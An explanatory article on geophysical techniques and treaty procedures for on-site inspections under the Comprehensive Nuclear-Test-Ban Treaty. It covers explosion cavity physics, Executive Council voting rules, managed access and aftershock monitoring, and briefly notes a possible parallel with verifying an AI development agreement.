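# Geophysical techniques in on-site inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and their lessons for an AI agreement

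## What inspectors would be looking for

An on-site inspection is the last verification measure of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), the 1996 agreement that bans all nuclear explosions. After a suspicious event, an international team would search an area of at most 1,000 square kilometres to try to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place there. Distant seismometers would already have located the event to within some kilometres. The team would have to find the exact spot, which may be a cavity about 24 metres across and more than a hundred metres down, and then show what made it. Most of the tools for this search come from geophysics, the measurement of the ground's physical properties, usually from the surface. The treaty is not in force and no real inspection has taken place, so everything known about using these tools for inspections comes from field tests, exercises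 and former test sites. Inspectors under an agreement limiting AI development might face the related problem of finding an undeclared underground data centre.

A dispute in early 2026 shows what inspectors might have to start from. The United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied, the Indian news site ThePrint reported. CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that prepares the treaty's verification system, answered that its sensors had picked up two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, and gave approximate coordinates for both. The coordinates put them about 59 kilometres apart, almost twice the side of a square of 1,000 square kilometres. Both events were too weak for the CTBTO to assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. An inspection might settle such a case, but CTBTO (2026) had said some days earlier that states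 can use the treaty's mechanisms for small explosions only once the treaty enters into force.

### The treaty and its monitoring network

Article I of the treaty, as printed in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), obliges each party "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The ban applies to explosions of any yield, which is the energy released, expressed as an equivalent weight of TNT. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature on 24 September. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 named states have deposited their ratifications, so any one of them can delay it.

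By the autumn of 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, including only 35 of the 44 whose ratification is required, according to Kommersant's guide *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the other nine. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga, the latest state to ratify, did so in July 2026 but is not one of the 44.

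The monitoring network works regardless, with more than 90% of its planned 337 facilities ready. They record seismic waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said in Chernenko's 2026 Kommersant interview, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, that its designers had aimed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT and that it now detects 500 tonnes anywhere on Earth. He expects it to become more sensitive, but never to detect explosions with yields near zero.

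Seismic waves can reveal where an event happened and how strong it was, and their form can help to separate an explosion from an earthquake, but they do not show whether the explosive was nuclear. Large chemical explosions also shake the ground. Before the first Soviet underground nuclear test, Soviet engineers fired chemical charges of 190 and 600 tonnes in a mountain in Kyrgyzstan to learn how deep a nuclear device had to be buried (Adushkin and Spivak, 2015, *Underground Explosions*). A state could also muffle a nuclear test by setting off the device in a large enough chamber, which according to the same book could reduce the seismic effect by a factor of a hundred. The network's radionuclide stations could prove that an explosion was nuclear, but only if enough radioactive material leaves the ground and reaches them.

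### What the explosion does to the rock

The device releases its energy within about a microsecond. According to Adushkin and Spivak, the pressure in the chamber then reaches 1 to 10 terapascals, at least ten million times atmospheric pressure, and the temperature reaches a million degrees or more. A shock wave spreads outward and vaporises the nearest rock. One kiloton (1,000 tonnes of TNT equivalent) vaporises a sphere about 2 metres in radius, and *Cavities Produced by Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Butkovich, 1976) puts the mass at about 70 tonnes. The rock melts out to 3 to 5 metres. The volume affected is roughly proportional to the energy, so these distances grow with the cube root of the yield, and an eight-kiloton explosion reaches twice as far as a one-kiloton explosion.

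The vaporised rock and steam then push the surrounding rock outward and open a cavity, which grows until the gas pressure has fallen to about the pressure exerted by the rock above. At one kiloton, this takes 30 to 50 milliseconds in hard rock and nearly twice as long in soft rock. Within seconds, molten rock begins to gather in a puddle on the cavity floor. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1989) notes that this melt, once solidified, holds most of the radioactive products, so it is the obvious target for a drill.

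Meanwhile the shock wave breaks rock further out. Adushkin and Spivak, drawing on studies at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in what is now Kazakhstan, describe a zone of intense, chaotic fracturing that extends to about 30 metres from a one-kiloton explosion, and a network of radial cracks beyond it that reaches 100 or even 130 metres. The fractured rock is more porous, and water and gas move through it differently. Further out still, the wave only squeezes the rock, which springs back. The wave then travels on as the seismic signal that distant stations record.

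As the cavity cools, its pressure drops and the roof may start to fall in. The void then moves upward as rubble piles up beneath it, leaving a column that specialists call a rubble chimney. The process stops when the rubble fills the void, since broken rock takes up more room than solid rock, when the remaining roof can support itself, or when the chimney reaches the surface and the ground sinks into a saucer-shaped crater. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, collapse typically takes a few hours but can take days or months. In alluvium (loose river sediment), it can begin within seconds, according to Adushkin and Spivak.

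A crater would make the inspectors' work much easier, but explosions in hard rock often don't leave one. Adushkin and Spivak give the chimney a height of four to six cavity radii in hard rock and eight to ten in softer rock. A cavity with a 12-metre radius in granite would therefore produce a chimney 48 to 72 metres high. If the explosion were 150 metres deep, the chimney would end some 80 to 100 metres below the surface. At the same depth in soft rock, a cavity with a 17-metre radius would produce a chimney of 136 to 170 metres, enough to reach the surface or nearly so. Some cavities in hard rock do not collapse at all. A 1.2-kiloton explosion in Semipalatinsk granite in 1968 made a cavity that stayed open. Butkovich reports that even where the roof has fallen in, drillers have found voids at the top of chimneys in granite.

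The damaged rock goes on settling for some time, producing tiny aftershocks. Their number falls off quickly, according to CTBTO's *On-site inspection techniques*, so an inspection starts with listening for them. Groundwater takes longer to recover. The heat and new fractures disturb the water table and can alter the water's chemistry. George Tuckwell, who led the geophysics work in a 2008 rehearsal at Semipalatinsk, writes in *Nuclear and present danger* (2009) that the effects on groundwater around one borehole still showed up in electrical and magnetic measurements some 30 years after the test.

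Radioactive gas is the least predictable trace. After the cavity stops growing, the surrounding rock rebounds and forms a compressed shell that closes fractures. Much of the gas is steam, which condenses when the cavity collapses and cold rock falls in, removing most of the pressure. Carbon dioxide and hydrogen do not condense, and enough of them can carry radioactivity up through the rubble. US tests ranged from those with no detectable release to the 1970 Baneberry test, which vented so heavily that observers tracked its radioactive material as far as the Canadian border. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* links Baneberry's venting to weak, water-soaked clay, a buried step of hard rock and a nearby fault. A violator with good geological advice would avoid all three, so inspectors cannot count on a leak.

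### How large a cavity to expect

Several published formulas link the size of the cavity to the yield, the rock and the depth. The one that Adushkin and Spivak quote first, from American work of the 1960s, assumes that the cavity stops growing when its gas pressure equals the weight of the overlying rock:

r = B × q^(1/3) / (ρ × W)^(1/4)

Here r is the cavity radius in metres, q the yield in kilotons, ρ the density of the rock in grams per cubic centimetre and W the depth in metres. B is a constant fitted to past explosions: 63.6 for salt, 65.9 for alluvium and 78.1 for tuff, a soft volcanic rock. Depth affects the radius less than yield does because it enters the formula as a fourth root, so doubling the depth shrinks the radius by only 16%.

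All later calculations use the same reference cavity, an empty sphere with a radius of 12 metres, centred 150 metres deep in rock with a density of 2.5 grams per cubic centimetre. For a one-kiloton explosion at that depth in that rock, density times depth (ρ × W) is 375, its fourth root is 4.4, and the three constants give radii of 14.5, 15 and 17.7 metres. Butkovich also cites a formula based on 46 explosions, which gives 14 to 20 metres depending on how much water the rock holds. The Office of Technology Assessment gives a rule of thumb of 55 feet times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, which comes to 17 metres.

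A radius of 12 metres is small for one kiloton but plausible in strong rock. Adushkin and Spivak fault the formula for having no term for rock strength, a defect that French tests in very strong Saharan granite had exposed. Surveys of real cavities put the radius for one kiloton at 8 to 12 metres in hard crystalline rock and 15 to 17 metres in tuff and alluvium, so the reference cavity corresponds to about one kiloton at the top of the hard-rock range. The match is loose because yield varies with the cube of the radius. The same 12 metres would correspond to 3.4 kilotons in the most resistant granite and about 0.35 kilotons in the softest ground. The CTBTO's web page gives a *diameter* of about 17 metres for one kiloton at 200 metres, with the caveat that rock type matters. That would fit strong granite, but the page may have confused diameter with radius, since the rule of thumb gives a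 radius of 17 metres.

The reference cavity is at a depth of 150 metres. Adushkin and Spivak put the minimum depth for containing one kiloton at 70 to 120 metres, and the first Soviet underground test, of 1.2 kilotons, took place at 118 metres. The United States was more cautious and set a minimum of 600 feet (183 metres) for even the smallest tests. A state that wanted to hide a test would have good reason to go deeper still, so the reference cavity is relatively easy for inspectors to find.

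Treating the cavity as an excavated hole also tends to overstate the gravity signal from a fresh cavity that has not collapsed. An empty sphere of this size lacks about 18,000 tonnes of rock, but an explosion displaces that rock rather than removing it. Butkovich found that the displaced rock mostly squeezes shut the air-filled pores around the cavity, if there are any. A porosity of 4% can absorb the whole volume within about four cavity radii. In the Gnome test, in salt with almost no pores, the ground surface bulged by some 19,000 cubic metres above a cavity of 28,000 cubic metres. Gravity surveys look for missing mass. If the explosion packs the displaced rock evenly into a shell around the void, the total mass is unchanged, and by Newton's shell theorem so is the gravity outside that shell. Real ground is less symmetrical, however, and a collapse moves the void closer to the surface.

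### What people leave, and which method responds

A test also needs a construction site. Workers sink a shaft or drive a tunnel, line the hole with steel casing, lower the device, run cables to recording instruments and plug the hole above the device. Tuckwell expects a state that wants to hide this work to clear the surface, but he thinks rig foundations, cable trenches, drilling waste and disturbed soil would probably survive in the upper few metres of ground. These remains are much closer to the inspectors' instruments than the cavity is, and some contain steel.

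Each geophysical method responds to a contrast in some physical property between the trace and the ground around it. Besides density, the relevant properties are:

- magnetisation, which is strong in steel and weak in most rocks;
- electrical conductivity, high in metal and salty water and very low in air;
- permittivity, the response of a material to an electric field, which governs how radar waves travel and reflect;
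- seismic velocity, the speed of vibrations through the ground, which drops in broken rock.

| Trace | Property that changes | Methods that respond |
|---|---|---|
| Open cavity, or void at the top of a chimney | Density, seismic velocity, conductivity | Gravity mapping, active seismic survey, resonance seismometry, deep electrical survey |
| Fractured zone and rubble chimney | Seismic velocity, density, conductivity | Active seismic survey, resonance seismometry, gravity mapping, deep electrical survey |
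| Disturbed groundwater | Conductivity | Deep electrical survey |
| Steel casing, pipes, cables | Magnetisation, conductivity, permittivity | Magnetic mapping, shallow conductivity survey, ground-penetrating radar |
| Filled trenches, foundations, buried drilling waste | Permittivity, conductivity, sometimes magnetisation | Ground-penetrating radar, shallow conductivity survey, magnetic mapping |
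| Shaft or tunnel | Density, conductivity, seismic velocity; permittivity near the surface | Gravity mapping, electrical survey, active seismic survey; radar for shallow parts |
| Rock still settling | None needed: the movement itself makes the signal | Passive recording of aftershocks |

None of these properties is unique to nuclear explosions. A limestone cave lacks mass just as an explosion cavity does, and an old factory leaves pipes, tanks and foundations. In the Semipalatinsk granite, Adushkin and Spivak report seismic velocities of 5 to 5.5 kilometres per second where the rock has few fractures and 4 to 4.3 where natural faults and weathering have weakened it, so a patch of low velocity may be only a fault zone. A large chemical explosion also leaves a cavity and broken rock. Geophysics can, however, reduce a search area of hundreds of square kilometres to a few places that deserve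 closer work.

To identify an explosion as nuclear, the team needs radioactive evidence, and one source is gas in the soil. *An Overview of Comprehensive Inspection Technologies Under Investigation* (2013) describes American field experiments on two kinds of gas that both the global network and inspectors look for: radioactive forms of xenon, which fission produces, and argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock. Some of the isotopes inspectors look for decay quickly, so the CTBTO wants sampling to begin as early as possible. If the gas has not reached the soil or has already decayed, the remaining evidence is in the solidified melt at the bottom of the cavity. The team can reach the melt only by drilling, so it must first locate the cavity.

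## The right to inspect: request, vote, timetable and access

An inspection team that arrives late will find less, because aftershocks die away and some of the radioactive gases decay. But the faster inspectors arrive, the less time the inspected state has to protect military secrets unrelated to nuclear testing. Article IV of the treaty and Part II of its Protocol (CTBTO edition) reduce delays by setting deadlines counted in hours, and protect secrets by limiting where inspectors may go and what they may use.

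The only permitted purpose of an inspection is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion has taken place in breach of the treaty and, as far as possible, to gather facts that help identify who carried it out. A state that has lowered a device into a shaft but not fired it therefore gives no grounds for an inspection. Some negotiators wanted inspections to cover explosions that appeared imminent as well. A draft printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1995) included such wording in square brackets, which marked text that delegations had not yet agreed, but the final treaty omits it.

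### The request and its evidence

Any party to the treaty may request an inspection, either on the territory of another party or in a place that no state controls, such as the high seas. The organisation's staff may not request one, although the 1995 draft had included that right as an option. Even if the monitoring network recorded a suspicious event, a government would have to make the accusation.

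States should first try to resolve their suspicions by asking for clarification. A state that is asked directly has 48 hours to answer. The question can also go through the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states that will be formed when the treaty enters into force. The Council must forward the question within 24 hours, the suspected state has 48 hours to reply, and the Council must pass on the answer within another 24. A state can request an inspection without first seeking clarification if it explains why in the request.

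Under paragraph 37 of Article IV, the request must be based on data from the international monitoring network, relevant technical information from "national technical means", or both. National technical means are a state's own monitoring, such as satellites or seismic stations outside the network. The state must obtain this information in a way consistent with generally recognised principles of international law. An informer's report is not technical information, so it would probably not support a request by itself, though it could prompt a government to look harder at its satellite images.

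Paragraph 41 of the Protocol lists what the request must contain:

- the event's estimated coordinates, depth and time, with margins of error;
- its probable environment, for example underground or under water;
- the state to be inspected and a map of the proposed inspection area;
- all the data on which the request relies;
- the result of any attempt at clarification, or the reason for not making one;
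- personal details of any observer the requesting state would like to send.

The duty to hand over all the data could be a problem for a government whose best evidence comes from a secret satellite. The Director-General, who heads the organisation's staff, sends the request to every party within 24 hours, so the government would have to choose between keeping the satellite secret and making its strongest case.

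The inspection area must be in one piece, no larger than 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. A circle with that area has a radius of just under 18 kilometres, so if the distant stations' estimate of the event's location is off by more than that, the team may search the wrong area. One inspection could not have covered both of the small seismic events of 22 June 2020, which were about 59 kilometres apart. Each would have needed a separate request, and no state has to accept two inspections on its territory at the same time.

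### The Executive Council's votes

The Director-General must acknowledge a request within two hours and inform the suspected state within six. That state then has 72 hours to offer an explanation, which the Director-General forwards to the Council. If the request is complete, the staff meanwhile start preparing the inspection. The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and approval requires at least 30 votes in favour.

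Since the rule counts only votes in favour, an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. Africa has ten seats, as does the group of North America and Western Europe. Latin America and the Caribbean has nine seats, and the group of South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East has eight. Eastern Europe has seven, as does the group of the Middle East and South Asia. A request needs votes from at least four of these six groups, because the three largest have 29 seats together, one short of the 30 votes required. The requesting state and the suspected state may join the debate but not vote.

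Later decisions follow different rules, and for two of them the Council's silence counts as consent.

| Decision | Time the Council has | Votes that decide, out of 51 | If the Council does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | 96 hours from the request | 30 in favour | No inspection |
| Continue beyond the initial period | 72 hours from the team's progress report | 26 against would stop it | The inspection goes on |
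| Drill | 72 hours from the team's proposal | 26 in favour | No drilling |
| Extend by up to 70 days | 72 hours from the team's request | 26 in favour | The inspection ends by day 60 |
| End early, if the team recommends it | 72 hours from the recommendation | 34 against would prevent it | The inspection ends |

It is therefore much harder to start an inspection than to keep one going. A request fails if 22 members do not vote for it, even if they only abstain. After the initial period, the inspection continues unless 26 members openly vote to send the team home. The inspectors again need votes in their favour to drill or to stay longer than 60 days.

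### From approval to the last day

The team must arrive within six days of the request at a point of entry, which is a border crossing or airport that the inspected state has named in advance. The state gets at least 24 hours' notice of the arrival. Once the team arrives, the state has 36 hours to bring it and its equipment to the inspection area, unless the two sides agree otherwise. Work must begin within 72 hours of the team's arrival, so the first measurement takes place at most nine days after the request.

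The days of the inspection count from the Council's approval, so travel uses up some of them. The initial period is the first 25 days, by the end of which the team has to send a progress report. If the Council took its full 96 hours to decide and every later step took as long as the rules permit, five of the 25 days would be gone before work began. Once it has the report, the Council may take up to three days to consider it, so the continuation period, in which most of the geophysical surveys become available, might begin as late as day 28. That would leave 32 days before the normal limit of 60.

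A team that makes quick progress can report before the 25-day limit, which brings forward the Council's deadline and therefore the surveys. But the team would have less time to search with the less intrusive methods, and a report with few findings might make it easier for the inspected state to find 26 votes against continuing. With the longest possible extension, the inspection would last 130 days.

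### People and equipment

No more than 40 members of the team may be in the country at once, except during drilling. In an inspection area of the maximum size, that is one person per 25 square kilometres. The 40 include interpreters, technicians and aircrew as well as inspectors. Nationals of the requesting or inspected state may not belong to the team. States nominate inspectors for a standing list, and each party may reject individuals for inspections on its own territory. It may not do so after receiving notice of an inspection, when an objection could be used to delay the team.

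The inspectors have immunities like those of diplomats. *On-Site Inspections*, a US commentary on the Protocol hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that even their hotel rooms are inviolable. The requesting state may send an observer, who can make recommendations to the team. The team must keep the observer up to date on its findings. The inspected state can turn the observer away, but the inspection report must record the refusal.

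Inspectors may use only equipment on a list that the Conference of the States Parties, the assembly of all members, is to adopt at its first session. That session can take place only after the treaty enters into force. The organisation's staff certify and seal the instruments, and the inspected state may check them at the point of entry. The state may exclude anything that is not approved and certified, or that does not conform to the inspection mandate, in which the Director-General sets out the area, the planned activities, the team and its equipment. It cannot otherwise refuse an instrument on the approved list, though it may restrict where and how the team uses it.

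### A closed list of techniques

The team may carry out only the eight groups of activities listed in paragraph 69 of the Protocol. Paragraph 70 sets out when each becomes available.

| Technique | Initial period | Continuation period | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position finding | Yes | Yes | If named in the team's request |
| Visual observation, photography, video, multispectral and infrared imaging | Yes | Yes | If named |
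| Gamma-radiation measurements | Yes | Yes | If named |
| Sampling of solids, liquids and gases | Yes | Yes | If named |
| Passive recording of aftershocks | Yes | Yes | If named |
| Resonance seismometry and active seismic surveys | No | Yes | If named |
| Magnetic and gravity mapping, ground-penetrating radar, electrical conductivity measurements | No | Yes | If named |
| Drilling for radioactive samples | Only after a separate vote | Only after a separate vote | If named, and only after a separate vote |

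Aftershock recording is thus the only geophysical technique in the initial period. The staging follows from a general rule in Article IV that inspectors should, wherever possible, start with the least intrusive procedures and use more intrusive ones only as needed. FAS adds the practical reason that the later techniques generally suit an area the team has already narrowed down, and many need heavy equipment that is hard to move.

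This order could leave the team short of time if the first search fails. If the aftershocks have already stopped and the team sees nothing unusual on the surface, it would still have to search the whole area with instruments that cover ground slowly, perhaps in only 32 days. It could ask for an extension, but it would need 26 votes in the Council and would have no results yet to show.

According to FAS, the Council could approve drilling even in the first 25 days, because the treaty lets the team propose it at any point. A team without gravity or active seismic data would rarely know where to drill, but early approval might matter if a fresh crater or a radioactive leak revealed the location.

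New instruments for a listed technique can be added to the equipment list fairly easily, but adding a new technique is harder. The treaty's simplified procedure for technical changes covers only some parts of the Protocol, and Part II is not one of them. Adding a technique to paragraph 69 would therefore take an amendment conference, where a single negative vote defeats a proposal. Any party could thus limit inspectors to the techniques that negotiators chose in 1996, even if geophysicists developed a promising new one.

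### Flights over the area

The team has a right to one overflight, lasting at most 12 hours in total, as early as practicable. The team may bring binoculars, a passive position finder, video cameras and hand-held still cameras, and the aircraft may not fly higher than 1,500 metres above the ground. At 100 kilometres an hour, an aircraft would cover 1,200 kilometres in 12 hours. Ignoring turns, it could cross an inspection area of the maximum size in parallel lines about 800 metres apart, which is close enough for the team to notice roads, buildings, spoil heaps and a crater.

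Any further flight needs the inspected state's agreement. On such flights the team may also use multispectral and infrared cameras, gamma-ray detectors and instruments for magnetic mapping. With that agreement, the team can take infrared images and gamma measurements from the air in the initial period, but paragraph 70 reserves magnetic mapping for the continuation period.

On the face of the treaty text, magnetic mapping is the only geophysical survey that inspectors could carry out from an aircraft. The wording of paragraph 69 suggests that they could also measure gravity or electrical conductivity from the air "as appropriate", but the same paragraph subjects all techniques to the rules on overflights, and the list of equipment for additional flights contains nothing for either measurement.

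The inspected state may provide the aircraft and crew, and may put two representatives on board alongside up to four members of the team. It can restrict the altitude, the number of passes or the type of measurement over sensitive sites. In exceptional cases and with reasonable justification, it can forbid flights over them, but it must then make every reasonable effort to offer another means of inspection.

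### Managed access

During an inspection, the inspected state has both a right and a duty to demonstrate that it has complied with the treaty. It must let the team move about the inspection area, but it may protect installations and information unrelated to the inspection. The rules that combine these demands, called managed access, allow the state to cover equipment with shrouds, for example. It may also limit a radiation measurement to showing whether the relevant types and energies of radiation are present, because a detector's full spectrum might reveal details of a legitimate military installation.

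In the initial period, inspectors may not enter buildings except to pass through one to a mine, large cavern or other excavation that has its entrance inside and that they cannot reach any other way. Without this exception, a state could block access to a test shaft by building a shed over it. In the continuation period, inspectors may enter other buildings if they can credibly demonstrate that their mandate requires it and that they cannot do the work from outside. The team and the state negotiate the terms, and the state may impose restrictions or, in exceptional cases, refuse.

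The state may also declare restricted-access sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in all, which is 5% of the largest permitted inspection area. It doesn't have to declare them at the start, but it must present a site's boundaries by the time the team asks to enter a place that includes part of it. FAS notes that the state may therefore never have to reveal some sites to the inspectors.

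Inspectors may place instruments up to the boundary of a site and look at all open places inside it. In a square site of 4 square kilometres, the centre is a kilometre from the nearest boundary. That distance hinders a seismometer recording aftershocks very little, but it is a serious obstacle for surveys that work only close to their target. The sites need to be only 20 metres apart, so a state could group about a dozen of them into a block about 7 kilometres on each side. Inspectors could still work from the narrow corridors between them.

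If the team credibly demonstrates to the state that it has to enter a restricted-access site to fulfil its mandate, the Protocol requires the state to admit some of its members for specific tasks. The team must first have made every reasonable effort to do the work from outside. However, another paragraph gives the state the final decision on any access. The FAS commentary shows that the United States saw this power as useful to itself, since it accepted that it might in exceptional cases have to deny inspectors entry.

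A state that exercises this final say to restrict access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means, and it must not use managed access to conceal a violation. The inspectors' report will describe how much access they received and what alternatives the state offered. The treaty does not prescribe what the Council should infer from a refusal, so a state hiding a violation might prefer a suspicious gap in the report to a discovery. A state that is hiding only a legal secret has a reason to find an alternative that resolves the inspectors' concerns.

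### Who sees the data

The inspected state may send representatives to watch everything the team does, and it is entitled to copies of all data the team collects in the inspection area. It may examine every photograph and keep those that show sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection. It may also insist that its own camera operator take the pictures. The team must return any material it has gathered that turns out to be irrelevant.

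Samples come under similar controls. The team should analyse them on site whenever possible, and the state's representatives may attend. It may send samples abroad only if it shows that it cannot do the necessary analysis on site, and at least two designated laboratories must then examine them. The state may keep a portion of each sample and take duplicates so that it can check the results independently.

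These rights protect an innocent state against mistakes and invented evidence. Its own geologists can examine the data on an anomaly and explain that it is an old mine. The same data would also help a guilty state by showing it how close the inspectors had come and where they were likely to go next.

### The verdict and the penalty for abuse

Inspectors report facts and do not decide whether the state has broken the treaty. When they finish, they have 24 hours to review their preliminary findings with the state's representative. The Director-General later shows the state a draft of the report, and the state has 48 hours to comment. The state's comments go into an annex, and the Director-General must adopt its proposed changes wherever possible. Inspectors who disagree with one another may have their observations attached to the report.

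The report then goes to all parties, and the Executive Council considers whether anyone has violated the treaty and whether the state that asked for the inspection abused its right to do so. Article IV sets no special majority for these conclusions, so the Council's ordinary rule for matters of substance would presumably apply. That rule requires two thirds of all members, or 34 votes, which is four more than are needed to approve an inspection. If a state does not correct the problem, the Conference can suspend its rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures, and it can bring the case to the United Nations. In urgent cases the Council can refer it there itself.

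The Council can also penalise a state that makes a frivolous or abusive request by making it pay for the preparations, suspending its right to request inspections, or barring it from serving on the Council for a time. The Council can do this only if it rejected the request or ended the inspection for that reason. A state that makes a request in good faith faces no penalty if it fails to get 30 votes or if its suspicion turns out to be wrong.

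### How negotiators reached the bargain

The treaty was negotiated at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), by the disarmament research group ACRONYM, gives the fullest account of the dispute over inspections. The United States and most Western delegations wanted inspectors to get in quickly, before evidence disappeared. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and several non-aligned countries worried more that their rivals would use inspections to harass them or to spy on military sites.

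The same fears divided delegations over national technical means, though along slightly different lines. Russia sided with the United States and most European states in wanting to use national data. They argued that a cheat could study the public monitoring network and design a test to escape it, but could not be sure what another country's satellites would see. China and Pakistan objected that only a few states had such satellites and could pick which images to show. They also worried that the treaty would set a precedent for legitimizing espionage. China wanted the network to have its own satellites, with equal access for everyone, but most states were unwilling to pay for them.

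France suggested admitting both kinds of evidence but giving them different weight. South Africa wanted the new organisation to evaluate national data before anyone relied on them. The United States rejected these compromises and called the issue a "treaty breaker". According to ACRONYM, officials in Washington expected that without clear permission to use national technical means, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would not certify to the Senate that the treaty was verifiable. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks in 1996, settled the matter largely in America's favour. His text admitted national data and added the condition about international law, which Russia understood to exclude espionage. China eventually accepted this and concentrated on the vote.

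The United States preferred what negotiators called a "red light" procedure, in which an inspection goes ahead unless a majority of the Council votes to stop it. Opponents of this procedure wanted a "green light" from two thirds or even three quarters of the members. Australia and Iran each offered a complete draft treaty with a compromise that would have made a short first phase easy to start and a more intrusive second phase hard to approve. In Australia's draft, an inspection requested on the basis of data from the monitoring network would have gone ahead unless two thirds of the Council objected, but one based only on national data would have needed two thirds in favour. In Iran's draft, only the network's data could have been grounds for a request, but stopping the first phase would have taken three quarters of the Council.

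The final treaty reversed that order, making it hard to win the vote to start an inspection but letting the inspection continue unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Ramaker's draft of May 1996 had required a simple majority to start, or 26 of 51 votes. The United States thought even this too strict but was willing to accept it. China refused, arguing that launching an inspection was a matter of substance and therefore required two thirds. In June, Britain, France, Russia and China were willing to accept three fifths, or 31 votes, but the United States would not go above a simple majority. In early August, after China had made clear that it would not sign without a concession, the United States and China agreed on 30 votes.

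The United States and other delegations also feared that any vote in the Council would cause delays in which evidence could disappear. Before the August talks on the number of votes, Ramaker's text had already set strict deadlines to guard against this. One option in the Conference on Disarmament's 1995 draft could have made the procedure slow, giving the suspected state five days to reply and a panel of experts ten days to assess the evidence before the Council received the panel's report. In the final text, the Council must decide within four days and the team must be in the country within six.

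States that feared intrusion obtained the closed list of techniques, the limits on flights and the rules on managed access. Israel had pressed for such protections early, in December 1994 papers proposing wording on access, confidentiality, and health and safety. According to ACRONYM, the result still left some of Israel's and Russia's concerns unmet. Ramaker had by then refused to reopen his text for countries that objected to its preamble or its conditions for entry into force. When he inserted the 30-vote rule for China, he presented it as one of several "procedural" changes.

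## Narrowing the search with aftershocks

Recording aftershocks is the only geophysical technique that inspectors may use in the first weeks, and it is well suited to searching a large area. Gravity and radar surveys have to pass close to their target, but a seismometer can detect a faint tremor from several kilometres away, so a few dozen small stations can continuously monitor most of a large inspection area at once. *Locating aftershocks using sparse PSM networks* (Häfner, Joswig and Walter, 2025) gives the goal as locating the test site to within a few hundred metres. A circle with a radius of 300 metres covers about 0.3 square kilometres, so success would shrink a search area of 1,000 square kilometres by a factor of more than 3,000. However, aftershocks become rarer by the day, and later techniques cannot recover any that the stations miss.

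### Why the ground keeps moving

*Seismic Aftershock Monitoring system (SAMS) der CTBTO*, a set of lecture slides by Joswig, describes two sources of aftershocks from an underground explosion. Some come from rock falling into the cavity. Others come from the surrounding rock, where the explosion has changed the stresses and left fractures close to slipping. These can occur some distance from the cavity, so a single aftershock does not show where the cavity is.

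Explosions cause fewer and weaker aftershocks than earthquakes of the same size. Size is measured on a logarithmic magnitude scale, where each additional unit means ten times the ground motion and about 32 times the energy. Aftershocks of an explosion are usually two to three units smaller than the explosion, according to *Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation* (2016), whereas the largest aftershock of an earthquake is typically little more than one unit smaller than the main shock. Explosion aftershocks also tend to be shallow, because they occur around the cavity or in the chimney above it, while most earthquakes start several kilometres down. Depth is weak evidence, though, because surface stations measure it less accurately than horizontal position.

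Joswig gives −1 as the magnitude of a typical explosion aftershock and −2 as the limit of what inspectors can monitor. (Magnitudes can be negative because the scale's zero is an arbitrary reference point.) An event of magnitude −2 releases about one thirty-millionth of the energy of the smallest earthquake that people normally feel. Inspectors try to record such small events because they are so numerous. In most sequences, the number of events above a given magnitude is about ten times the number above a magnitude one unit higher, a pattern called the Gutenberg-Richter law. A network that can detect magnitude −2 should therefore record about ten times as many aftershocks as one that stops at −1.

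### What a week of delay costs

The Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori found in the 1890s that the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main shock. In its simplest form, his law is

rate = K / t

where t is the time in days and K is the rate on day 1. Adding up the rate between two dates gives the expected number of aftershocks:

N = K × ln(t₂ / t₁)

If K is 10 events a day, about 11 aftershocks occur between days 10 and 30, but only about 5 between days 30 and 50. The next table applies the same formula to teams that record for 20 days but start at different times after the explosion.

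| Recording starts | Expected aftershocks in 20 days | Lost by starting a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 20 | 9 |
| Day 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Day 17 | 8 | 2 |
| Day 24 | 6 | 1 |
| Day 31 | 5 | |

An inspection team misses far more aftershocks in the first week of delay than in any later week, and the treaty's timetable takes up most of that week. The team may start work as late as nine days after the request, so a start on day 10 assumes that a government made its request within about a day of the explosion. If the government first spent three weeks analysing data and seeking clarification, the team would record fewer than half as many aftershocks.

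Real aftershock sequences fade at different speeds. In *An Explosion Aftershock Model with Application to On-Site Inspection*, Ford and Labak looked for explosions with good records of aftershock times and magnitudes, and found only three that met their needs. They fitted a more general form of Omori's law, rate = K / t^p, in which a larger exponent p means a faster decline. The daily rates below are calculated from their fitted values and count all aftershocks down to five magnitude units below the main shock.

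| Main shock | Rock | Yield and depth | p | Events a day, day 1 | Events a day, day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft 1352, Semipalatinsk, 1989 | Granite | 35 kilotons, 550 m | 1.06 | 340 | 9 |
| Benham, Nevada, 1968 | Strong (welded) tuff | 1,150 kilotons, 1,402 m | 1.36 | 260 | 3 |
| Non-Proliferation Experiment, Nevada, 1993 | Weaker tuff | 1 kiloton, chemical, 390 m | 1.53 | 130 | 0.7 |
| Typical earthquake, southern California | Various | | 1.08 | 760 | 19 |

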